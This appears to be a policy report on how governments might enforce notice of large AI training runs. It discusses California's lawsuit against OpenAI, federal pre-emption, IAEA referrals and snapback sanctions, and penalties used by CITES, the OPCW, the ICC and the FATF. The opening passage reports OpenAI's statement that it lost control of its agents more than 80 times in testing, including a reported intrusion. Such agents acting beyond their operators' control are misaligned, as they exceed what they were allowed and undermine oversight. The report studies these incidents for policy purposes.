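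The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoena with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the department that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

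The lawsuit rests on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. It also argues that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. (Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had used the Unfair Competition Law against five AI companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).)

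The state does not base either of its two claims on SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is similar to the Midas Project's allegation about the Codex release.

The general laws give Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits from it, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalty could be small. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, and held both named OpenAI entities liable:

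80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

This is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if a court counted the violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled. But for a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it tests its models would probably matter more than either sum, and SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

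OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

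The case shows that an attorney general can act quickly when a specialised law doesn't apply. Bonta sued about four months after the intrusion, without any referral from the Office of Emergency Services. But the victim had gone public, the company had admitted the basic facts, and political interest was intense. He would have none of these advantages with an unreported training run. The run may harm nobody at first, and the state could struggle to show that the developer had misled anyone, because there would be no notice to compare against the facts. Such a case would be closer to the Midas Project's complaint, which concerned compliance and involved no visible damage.

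### What do the White House accord and the FTC inquiry add?

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with President Trump on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". Ignoring the accord is not in itself illegal, and officials have no new penalty to seek against a signatory that ignores it.

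The accord could still matter indirectly. California's lawsuit depends partly on the gap between what OpenAI said about its safeguards and what it allegedly did. If a company publicly promises strong controls and doesn't have them, an attorney general could use the promise as evidence of deception. Nobody has yet tried this with the accord. It would work only if the state could find out what controls the company had, and the subpoena dispute in California suggests this is difficult.

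The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has more legal power. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă* relays a Reuters report that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories over risks to consumers. Reuters called it the first official enforcement investigation in the United States to focus on the dangers of AI agents that act on their own. The investigation covers the whole industry, so OpenAI can't easily claim the FTC singled it out.

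The FTC can demand documents from companies, so it might learn of incidents that no state law requires them to report. Its investigations are mostly confidential, and it can end one without a public decision. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, so it usually obtains an order first and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Since no federal law requires notice of a training run, the FTC would need to show that a developer had deceived or harmed consumers, and not disclosing a run would not be enough on its own.

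### Could the federal government override the state laws?

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. If Congress pre-empted state reporting duties without creating its own, those duties would disappear much as the federal one did in 2025. Congress had not done this by the end of November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main attempts over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement, none of which is a statute.

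The executive order, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. This argument could weaken state regulation of the laboratories the FTC is investigating. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

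Federal pressure can affect state AI laws before any court rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and in May, before a ruling, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. In Utah, a bill would have required developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report safety incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state senate's majority leader in February that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and it died in the senate. The White House's opposition may not have been the only reason, but the bill had passed a state House committee without dissent. Its author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

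The most important change since October is a proposed revision to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that covers developers training models above 10^26 FLOP. As introduced in July, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state acts. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would replace this ban with a minimum standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the bill would survive, although the sponsors had not released the full new text.

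Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a complete ban on state rules less likely. Under a federal minimum standard, someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". That could be hard if a state required incident reports sooner than the federal law did, but for fewer kinds of incident. A developer facing a penalty would have good reason to argue the point in court.

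## What followed when nuclear inspectors referred states to the UN Security Council?

The best-documented referrals between states concern nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check the declarations, an arrangement called safeguards. The agency has few penalties, so it reports states that commit serious breaches to the UN Security Council. It made five such reports between 1993 and 2011, and the Council imposed sanctions within a year in only one case.

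### From an inspector's finding to the Council

Pierre Goldschmidt once headed the IAEA's safeguards department. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, divides the procedure in the agency's statute into five steps:

1. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who runs the agency.
2. The director general passes the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit.
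3. The Board formally finds the state in non-compliance.
4. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach at once.
5. The Board reports the state to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The IAEA Board can decline to find a state in non-compliance even when the evidence is good. In 2004 the director general reported that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared experiments, and a few months later that Egypt had repeatedly failed to report nuclear material and facilities. The Board made no finding against either state. Its chairman summed up the discussion and encouraged both to keep cooperating. Goldschmidt thinks both were clear cases of non-compliance and that politics partly explains the Board's leniency towards South Korea. Iran later cited this inconsistent treatment to argue that its own referral had no legal basis.

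The Board must report a state to the Council after finding it in non-compliance, but the statute sets no time limit. According to the news site MyJoyOnline, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006, in separate resolutions. In *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Murphy (2026) dates the second finding against Iran to 12 June 2025 and the report to 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the second finding.

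No state has a veto on the Board, which decides such matters by simple majority. Russia and China voted against reporting Iran in 2026 and lost by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions.

The Board can also act without the Council, though not very forcefully. It censured Iran in June 2024 by 20 votes to 2, but USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* notes that the resolution was non-binding. The Board can also suspend the agency's technical help to a state, ask it to return nuclear material and equipment, and suspend its rights as a member. The Board cut most of North Korea's technical help in June 1994, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

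### Which referrals led to a resolution?

The table covers the five referrals and the new one against Iran. It lists Board votes as for, against and abstaining, and measures all times from the date of the referral.

| Referral | Breach | Board vote | Council's response | Time elapsed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | Refused access to two sites suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste | 28–2–4 | Resolution 825, urging compliance; no sanctions | 40 days | Froze its plutonium programme in 1994 under a deal with the United States |
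| North Korea, February 2003 | Expelled inspectors, so the agency could no longer account for its material | 31–0–2 | Closed talks; no resolution until it tested missiles | 41 months | First nuclear test in October 2006 |
| Libya, March 2004 | Ran a secret weapons programme | Consensus | Statement welcoming its cooperation | 43 days | Gave up the programme |
| Iran, February 2006 | Concealed nuclear activities for many years | 27–3–5 | Statement, then a binding demand, then sanctions | 53, 177 and 322 days | Kept enriching uranium; accepted limits in 2015 |
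| Syria, June 2011 | Very probably built an undeclared reactor | 17–6–11 | Closed talks; no resolution | No decision | Questions stayed open for more than a decade |
| Iran, September 2026 | Failed to explain uranium traces; refused access to bombed sites | 23–3–8 | Briefing in October; no resolution publicly known | No decision | Unresolved |

The Security Council passed no resolution in response to three of the first five referrals. One of the three concerned Libya, where no resolution was needed because the country had already agreed to dismantle its programme. The IAEA Board reported that case "for information purposes only".

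The Council's failure to respond to North Korea in 2003 was more serious. Scoop's *IAEA sends North Korea Crisis to Security Council* reported that the Board had declared it could not verify whether North Korea was diverting material to weapons. China voted for the referral, but then both China and Russia resisted action in the Council. They preferred negotiations, and North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear device, three years and eight months after the referral.

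Syria's case had weaker support from the start. *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) puts the Board's vote at nearly three to one in favor of referral, not counting 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Either could block a resolution in the Council, and the referral went no further there than a closed discussion.

How the Council's permanent members vote on the Board gives some idea of what the Council will do. Sanctions followed the 2006 vote to report Iran, which Russia and China both supported, but nothing followed the 2011 referral, which both opposed. However, China's vote in 2003 shows that a government can support a referral and still oppose acting on it.

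### How much did the referrals change?

The outcome in a referred state, good or bad, may not have resulted from the referral. Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, and the IAEA Board reported the case to the Security Council three months later. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, almost four years before the Board referred Syria. North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in 1994 through direct talks with the United States, which had considered bombing its reactor.

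Iran's referral in 2006 is the best evidence that referral can work. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council first ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and cooperate with inspectors, then adopted a series of sanctions when it refused. Iran still expanded from a test line of 164 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000 by 2013. It accepted limits in 2015, but by then the United States and the EU had also cut off much of its oil trade and banking, so we can't tell how much the UN sanctions contributed.

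The threat of a referral had arguably achieved more. In November 2003 the director general gave the Board a damning report on Iran. On the same day, Iran told the agency that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. According to Goldschmidt, this was the main reason the Board didn't refer Iran to the Security Council then. That bargain was already breaking down when the Board made the referral in February 2006. In response, Iran stopped allowing the wider inspections, and the agency lost some of its access.

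The 2026 referral has weaker backing. Iran's ambassador said that American and Israeli airstrikes had made safe access to its nuclear sites "materially impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). This is a reasonable excuse for the bombed sites, at least while the fighting continues. But according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council on 27 October that Iran was also withholding access to the sites that had not been attacked, except the Bushehr power plant.

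The Council could hold that meeting despite Russian and Chinese opposition because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. Members adopted the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. So nine members are enough to get a referral heard, but any permanent member can block a binding decision.

### How snapback reverses the veto

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back, so the drafters added a procedure known as snapback:

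1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments, which starts a 30-day period.
2. Any Council member can propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so after ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes. As usual, the resolution passes only if at least 9 of the 15 members support it and no permanent member votes against it.
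4. If the Council has not adopted the resolution by the end of the thirtieth day, the old sanctions apply again.

The change lies in what the Council has to agree on:

ordinary rule: no sanctions unless 9 members vote for them and no permanent member objects

snapback: sanctions return unless 9 members vote for relief and no permanent member objects

Under the ordinary rule, Russia alone could protect Iran by vetoing sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions returned unless the Council voted to continue the relief, so Russia had no sanctions resolution to veto, and France, Britain and the United States could each veto the relief. Even without a veto, sanctions would return if seven members abstained or voted no.

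Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that the Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief on 19 September and that another attempt failed later that month. Each draft got only four votes, so the Western members didn't need to use their vetoes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the procedure began.

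Snapback still had limits. It could restore only sanctions that the Council had adopted before 2015, with Russian and Chinese votes. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, almost every other Council member replied that it no longer had the right to. The procedure was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, three weeks after the Europeans completed it.

### Do the restored sanctions apply?

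Russia and China say that snapback never took effect. In 2025 they argued that the three European governments had skipped the deal's dispute-settlement procedure. At the Council's June 2026 meeting, China's representative added that members had never reached consensus on the matter. In Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), a Chinese diplomat traces the dispute to America's withdrawal from the deal and its strikes on Iran during negotiations. Iran holds that Resolution 2231 lost all effect when it expired, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

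The argument about consensus is weak, since snapback existed so that sanctions could be restored without it. The argument about expiry fails if the sanctions had already returned three weeks earlier, because the resolution ended the old sanctions for good only if nobody had restored them before it expired. The complaint about American conduct has more political force, but the United States didn't start the procedure. Britain told the Council that it, France and Germany had acted "in full accordance" with the resolution, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. The UN Secretariat also treats the sanctions as restored and has put the list of sanctioned people and companies back online.

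The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, block arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to ETV Bharat. States that accept the sanctions can enforce them, but the UN bodies that should supervise them barely function. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the sanctions committee had no chair and no panel of experts. Russia's ambassador said his country would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances".

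A week later Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the experts' mandate. Eleven members supported it, according to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* gives 26 September as the mandate's end date. The Secretary-General had proposed experts for the panel a year earlier, but the members never approved them, so the mandate ended before the panel had done any work.

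The two countries have also used procedural means. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia's representative said that Russia and China had blocked the Council's programme of work for March 2026, partly to prevent a briefing by the committee. In June, Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions for the time being, so that a working committee would not be needed, but there is no evidence that the Council took this up.

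The General Assembly debated the September veto on 1 October. A rule it adopted in 2022 requires it to meet within ten working days of any veto, where countries that cast one can publicly explain why. The Assembly can't override the veto, and its president sends the Council a summary of the debate.

Snapback made the sanctions return automatically, but appointing the chair and the experts still required new decisions that Russia and China could block. If the drafters had also provided for monitors who stayed in place until the Council voted to remove them, a veto would have kept them there. Instead, there is no UN panel to investigate countries suspected of breaking the sanctions.

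### Goldschmidt's resolution in advance

Snapback works only where there are earlier sanctions to restore. Goldschmidt wanted the Council to decide the consequences of non-compliance before it knew which state would be next. It would adopt a general resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members. If the IAEA's Board found a state in non-compliance and the state didn't cooperate fully, it would have to suspend its most sensitive nuclear work for a time, including uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. The obligation would already exist when the Board made its finding, so a permanent member could no longer veto it.

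A second general resolution would cover states that try to leave the treaty after the IAEA has found them in non-compliance, as North Korea did in 2003. The Council would declare in advance that such a withdrawal threatened international peace, and the state would have to surrender the nuclear equipment and material it had received under safeguards. Goldschmidt (2008) also drafted a model protocol that would temporarily give inspectors wider powers in states that had broken the rules.

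The plan is attractive because governments find it easier to agree on a rule when they don't yet know whether it will hurt an ally, and because states that keep their commitments lose nothing. But it moves the political fight from the Council to the Board. If a finding automatically stopped a country's enrichment, its allies on the Board would have a stronger reason to vote against the finding.

Goldschmidt also proposes that the Board treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the director general says otherwise. Critics could make a similar objection here, that officials would then hide breaches in the agency's annual report. He replies that officials could not risk covering up something that might later prove to be a sign of undeclared nuclear activities, and that the Board can always soften a finding, as it did for Libya. His reply is persuasive about the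 inspectors, who have a professional reputation to protect, but less so about the Board, which avoided findings on South Korea and Egypt even though a finding carried no automatic penalty.

Another objection is that real cases are too varied for fixed consequences. Findlay (2015) studies the agency's record since 1991 in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* and concludes that none of its cases followed the simple path laid down in the statute. He argues that the process can't be "machine-like and automatic" because the agency needs room for diplomatic solutions. His argument is about the whole process rather than Goldschmidt's resolutions in particular, but it applies to them too. An automatic suspension might have disrupted the talks with Iran in 2003, when it was offering more than the rules required. Goldschmidt's version leaves some room for diplomacy by sparing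 a state that cooperates fully, but someone would have to judge what full cooperation means.

Many governments also dislike the Council making law for all states. Several complained in 2004 when it ordered every country to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Goldschmidt's rules would mainly have restricted states without nuclear weapons, while the five permanent members, all of which have them, would have kept their enrichment plants and their vetoes.

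The Council never adopted either resolution. In 2009 it promised to address any withdrawal from the treaty without delay, but it set no consequence for withdrawing. During the war in Ukraine, the Atlantic Council published another call for the Security Council to adopt a binding general rule on withdrawal. No state has had to explain a vote against Goldschmidt's plan, so the reasons it failed are partly guesswork. Most likely, the permanent members want to stay free to decide each case for themselves. The plan would require them to give up some of that freedom for a benefit that depends on future cases nobody can predict.

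### What is different about AI?

Governments are responsible to the IAEA for all the nuclear material on their territory, and most of the states it has referred were running the secret programmes themselves. Private companies carry out most large training runs, so an international body that found an undeclared run would first have to work out whether the government knew about it. South Korea is probably the closest nuclear precedent. Its government told the IAEA about the experiments itself, saying that scientists at a state institute had done them without its knowledge, and it was not referred. A government that reports a company's hidden run might also avoid a referral.

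Time is a harder problem. The Council took 322 days after the referral to impose sanctions on Iran, long enough for a developer to finish three consecutive 90-day training runs and more than half of a fourth. A 30-day process like snapback could bring sanctions into force before a single run ended, but only if someone noticed the run and gave notice by day 60, and the sanctions would not themselves stop the training.

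Delay also does more lasting damage with AI than with uranium, because developers can copy a finished model. Murphy reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the 2025 attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of it is still at one site. Inspectors who get in years late can weigh uranium and arrange its removal, but they can't be sure they have found every copy of a model's weights. Late sanctions could still make it harder for a developer to buy chips for its next run.

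The permanent members' veto is the greatest obstacle to enforcement through the Council. All the states that the IAEA has referred lacked a veto and had to hope that Russia or China would protect them. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, could each veto a resolution against itself. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain when the Council votes on a dispute to which it is a party, but this rule covers only recommendations on peaceful settlement, not sanctions.

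An AI agreement with a snapback clause could formally remove this protection. If the United States hid a training run, China could bring back sanctions by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted, and the United States could do the same to China. But both governments would first have to accept the clause and a set of sanctions that could return. Russia and China accepted such a clause for Iran, then refused to recognise the returned sanctions even though they targeted another country. The United States or China would have a much stronger motive to refuse if it were the target, and few of its trading partners could afford to enforce the sanctions.

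## How have other international bodies penalised non-cooperation without the Security Council?

Several international bodies can penalise a member state without the Security Council's approval, so a permanent member can't use its veto to protect an ally. The body that could interrupt a country's trade in wildlife and the one that could make investors wary of a country have been more effective than the others. A court that could only publish a finding and an organisation that could only take away a vote achieved very little.

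| Body | Duty | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | Arrest suspects; hand over evidence | Judges find a failure to cooperate | Assembly of member states, sometimes the Security Council | None laid down | Resolutions, no known sanctions |
| Chemical weapons organisation | Declare and destroy all chemical weapons | Proven use and a missed deadline | Two-thirds of the members voting | Loss of vote and offices | No full declaration before Syria's government fell |
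| CITES (wildlife trade) | File a report every year | Three missed years in a row | A standing committee | Recommended halt to wildlife trade | 46 of 64 late states filed before a suspension |
| Financial Action Task Force | Control money laundering | Serious gaps in a country's controls | Its members, by consensus | Public listing | Smaller capital inflows |
| World Trade Organization | Keep to trade rules | A ruling by a panel | All members, after any appeal | Tariffs imposed by the winner | Losers can block the ruling by appealing |

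### Court findings with no penalty attached

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It has no police, so its member states must arrest suspects who enter their territory. If a state fails to do this, the judges can make a formal finding under Article 87(7) of the court's statute and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, where every member has a seat. They can also refer it to the Security Council if the Council sent the case to the court. The statute doesn't say what either body should do next.

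The Council had referred the conflict in Darfur to the court, and in 2009 the judges issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president. He kept visiting other countries for years. A list of decisions kept by the ICC Assembly of States Parties includes a July 2016 referral to both the Assembly and the Council over one of these trips. A year later the judges noted that six such referrals had led to no measures against any host government. They found that South Africa should have arrested Bashir in 2015, but didn't refer it because they thought a referral would achieve nothing. In December 2017 they found that Jordan had also failed to arrest him, and they did refer it. In May 2019, after Sudan's army had overthrown Bashir, the appeal judges upheld the finding against Jordan but cancelled the referral because the first judges had treated Jordan more harshly than South Africa.

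Another case on the same list is closer to a reporting duty because it concerned information. Prosecutors wanted records from Kenya for their case against its president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and complained that the government was withholding them. They dropped the charges in December 2014 for lack of evidence. The judges did not refer Kenya to the Assembly until September 2016, when there was no longer a trial in which to use the records.

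More recent findings came faster but had no more effect. President Putin, whom the court also wants to arrest, visited Mongolia in early September 2024. Three days before he arrived, Mongolia asked the court for consultations, and it later argued that this request showed compliance. The judges rejected that argument, according to ASIL, the American Society of International Law, and issued their finding of non-cooperation on 24 October, about seven weeks after the visit. Weatherall, in *Introductory Note to Finding Under Art. 87(7) of the Rome Statute*, describes it as the latest step in the court's long effort to make its members cooperate. According to a later report by the ICC Assembly of States Parties, the Assembly took note of the finding and urged members to consult the court effectively. Mongolia imports most of its fuel from Russia, so an arrest could have harmed it badly, whereas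 the Assembly's resolution had almost no consequences for it.

Hungary hosted Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, from 3 to 6 April 2025 despite an International Criminal Court (ICC) warrant for his arrest. The court's judges found on 24 July that Hungary had breached its duty to arrest him, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Referral by the Presidency of the International Criminal Court of Hungary's Non-Compliance* (2025), and the court referred the finding to the Assembly's president. Hungary had announced during the visit that it would leave the court, so it probably cared little about its reputation among the court's members.

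### Suspending Syria's vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to declare and destroy all their chemical weapons and never use them. The treaty's organisation, the OPCW, checks the declarations. In 2020 its investigators found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made them, and Syria missed the deadline.

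According to Syria Direct, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can't expel a member, but it can suspend a member's rights or recommend that other states take collective measures. It can also bring especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Russia and China could have vetoed any sanctions in the Council, so France and 45 other countries asked the OPCW's members to suspend Syria's rights themselves. Diplomat Magazine (2021) identifies the relevant provision as paragraph 2 of Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

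The members voted on 21 April 2021. Eighty-seven supported the motion, 15 opposed it and 34 abstained. It needed two-thirds, and abstentions didn't count:

87 ÷ (87 + 15) = 85 percent

If abstentions had counted, the share would have been 87 out of 136, or 64 percent, and the motion would have failed. Russia, China and Syria voted against it, but their votes had no special weight. According to a United Nations account of the meeting, Russia later complained in the Security Council that the decision broke with the organisation's long practice of consensus and damaged its credibility. Russia was partly right, since the organisation had never before suspended a member's rights, but keeping to consensus would have allowed Syria to block its own punishment.

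*States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that Syria lost its right to vote, stand for election to the executive council and hold any office. DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021) calls the measure "largely symbolic". The members would restore these rights once they decided Syria had declared everything. The government didn't meet that condition in the next three and a half years, and rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new authorities invited inspectors in, but the change of government explains this much better than the loss of voting rights.

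### When a country stops filing reports

The closest precedent for a pure reporting duty comes from the trade in animals and plants. Under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, known as CITES, each member state must report its trade in protected species by 31 October of the following year. CITES's *Submission of Annual Reports* (2025) describes what happens to a state that stops reporting:

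1. The secretariat checks its table of reports and lists the states that have missed three years in a row without a good reason.
2. The Standing Committee, a smaller group of member governments, confirms which states have failed to report.
3. The secretariat sends those states a reminder, and they have 60 days to file.
4. If a state still hasn't filed, the secretariat tells all members that they should not authorise trade in protected species with it.
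5. When the missing reports arrive, the secretariat withdraws the recommendation.

The fourth step is only a recommendation, and each government carries it out through its own permits and customs officers. The next table covers six rounds between 2013 and 2023. "In force" means the suspension still applied in early 2025.

| Committee's decision | States named | Filed in time | Suspended | How long the suspension lasted |
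|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 14 | 9, and 2 a few days late | 3 | Djibouti 4 months; Lesotho 4 years; Afghanistan in force |
| January 2016 | 14 | 11 | 3 | Solomon Islands 16 days; Sao Tome and Principe 10 months; Grenada in force |
| November 2017 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Saint Vincent 9 days; Dominica 107 days; Djibouti in force |
| October 2018 | 9 | 6 | 3 | Solomon Islands 4 days; Iceland and Saint Kitts 12 days |
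| March 2022 | 11 | 8 | 3 | Chad 21 days; Libya 15 months; Sao Tome and Principe 34 months |
| November 2023 | 11 | 8 | 3 | Saint Vincent less than a day; Brunei 46 days; Somalia in force |

The committee named states 64 times. In 44 cases the reports arrived by the deadline, and in two more they arrived up to five days late, before the secretariat had acted. In the other 18 cases the secretariat announced a suspension, and eight of these suspensions ended within seven weeks. Some governments had evidently been able to report all along. Bhutan sent five years of reports within the 60 days, according to CITES's *Soumission des rapports annuels* (2017).

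The figures alone can't rule out that many of these states would have filed eventually without a threat, but a second report offers a useful comparison. In 2013 members also owed a report, due every two years, on their laws and enforcement, and the rule on suspending trade didn't cover it. CITES's *Late Submission or Non-Submission of National Reports* (2014) says that a large number of members had not sent theirs several months after the deadline, and the secretariat could only suggest that the committee urge them to. The comparison is imperfect because the second report was a different and perhaps harder document. But the same governments were dealing with the same secretariat, and they seem to have taken the report with a penalty more seriously.

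The timing also suggests that the threat of suspension prompts states to report. Saint Vincent submitted its missing reports on the day the secretariat announced its suspension in January 2024, and the Solomon Islands took four days in 2019. CITES's *Submission of Annual Reports* (2022), which records the Solomon Islands case, also lists 21 members that were three years behind by early 2022, including Australia and Iceland. The committee later named only 11 states. The other ten had presumably filed or given a good reason by then, so some states may respond as soon as they see their names in a committee paper.

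The penalty works less well on governments in turmoil. Afghanistan, Somalia and Libya were among those suspended longest, and a government that barely controls its territory may be unable to compile trade statistics. One round of the penalty also doesn't get every state to report on time. Saint Vincent, Djibouti, the Solomon Islands, and Sao Tome and Principe each appear twice in the last column. CITES's *Submission of Annual Reports* (2018) announced that "for the first time ever" no member was three years behind, but the last of those three reports wasn't due for several more weeks, and the committee then named nine states.

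Sao Tome and Principe filed its missing reports in 2025, but a separate suspension of its commercial trade stayed in place. According to CITES's *Withdrawal of recommendation to suspend trade for non-submission of annual reports* (2025), this was because the country had made too little progress on a national law to carry out the treaty. It may have filed the reports to clear one of two obstacles to that trade.

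The procedure is also slow. Brunei's suspension began on 12 January 2024, more than two years after its first missing report in the 2023 round was due on 31 October 2021. CITES's *Submission of Annual Reports* (2023) had warned that Brunei was two years behind, but the rule allowed no penalty until it missed a third report. The committee also has to meet to apply the test, even though the test is mechanical. CITES (2020) noted that 16 members were at least three years behind but expected the committee to wait until its next regular meeting to decide. The next round of decisions came in March 2022.

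CITES is a limited model for training runs for two reasons. First, every CITES member must report every year, so the secretariat can tell when a report is missing. A regulator that requires notice only of large runs can't tell, because it doesn't know who has started one. It could fix this by requiring every large developer to report each year, even if only to declare that it had trained nothing above the threshold. Second, the CITES rule that suspends trade when a report is missing doesn't address false reports, which is a harder problem to fix.

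### What does a place on the gray list cost?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors examine a country's laws and how well the authorities apply them. If they find serious weaknesses, the members can put the country on a public "gray list" until it fixes them. The FATF also keeps a blacklist for the worst cases and calls on its members to take countermeasures against those countries.

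Gray-listing a country doesn't require anyone to stop doing business there. The penalty comes from banks and investors, who may expect more risk and paperwork and move their money elsewhere. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) used machine learning to separate the effect of listing from other differences between countries. They estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, which is a very large effect.

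Later work suggests a smaller effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. One of its two methods is a statistical model, again using machine learning, that controls for many other influences on the flows. The other compares the flows just before and just after the FATF publishes its decision, assuming that little else changes at that moment, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows changed less, and that result was less robust.

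For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, the later estimate means a loss of $325 million to $650 million in inflows each quarter. A fall of 7.6 percent of GDP would be $1.9 billion. The two studies use different data and count different flows, so one doesn't simply correct the other. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* also points out that firms may pull back during the assessment, and a comparison around the date of listing misses that earlier withdrawal. Both studies find a loss of inflows, but its size is uncertain by a factor of three or more.

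These figures measure the penalty rather than its effect on a government's behaviour, but there is some evidence that listing does change behaviour. The FATF listed Turkey from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025, and removed each after it had made the reforms the FATF asked for. Both were already FATF members when they were listed, so although members decide by consensus, in practice one unwilling government couldn't keep itself off the list. A powerful government with allies may be better able to avoid listing. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but put it on neither list, although Ukraine had asked for Russia to be listed.

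### When the loser can block the ruling

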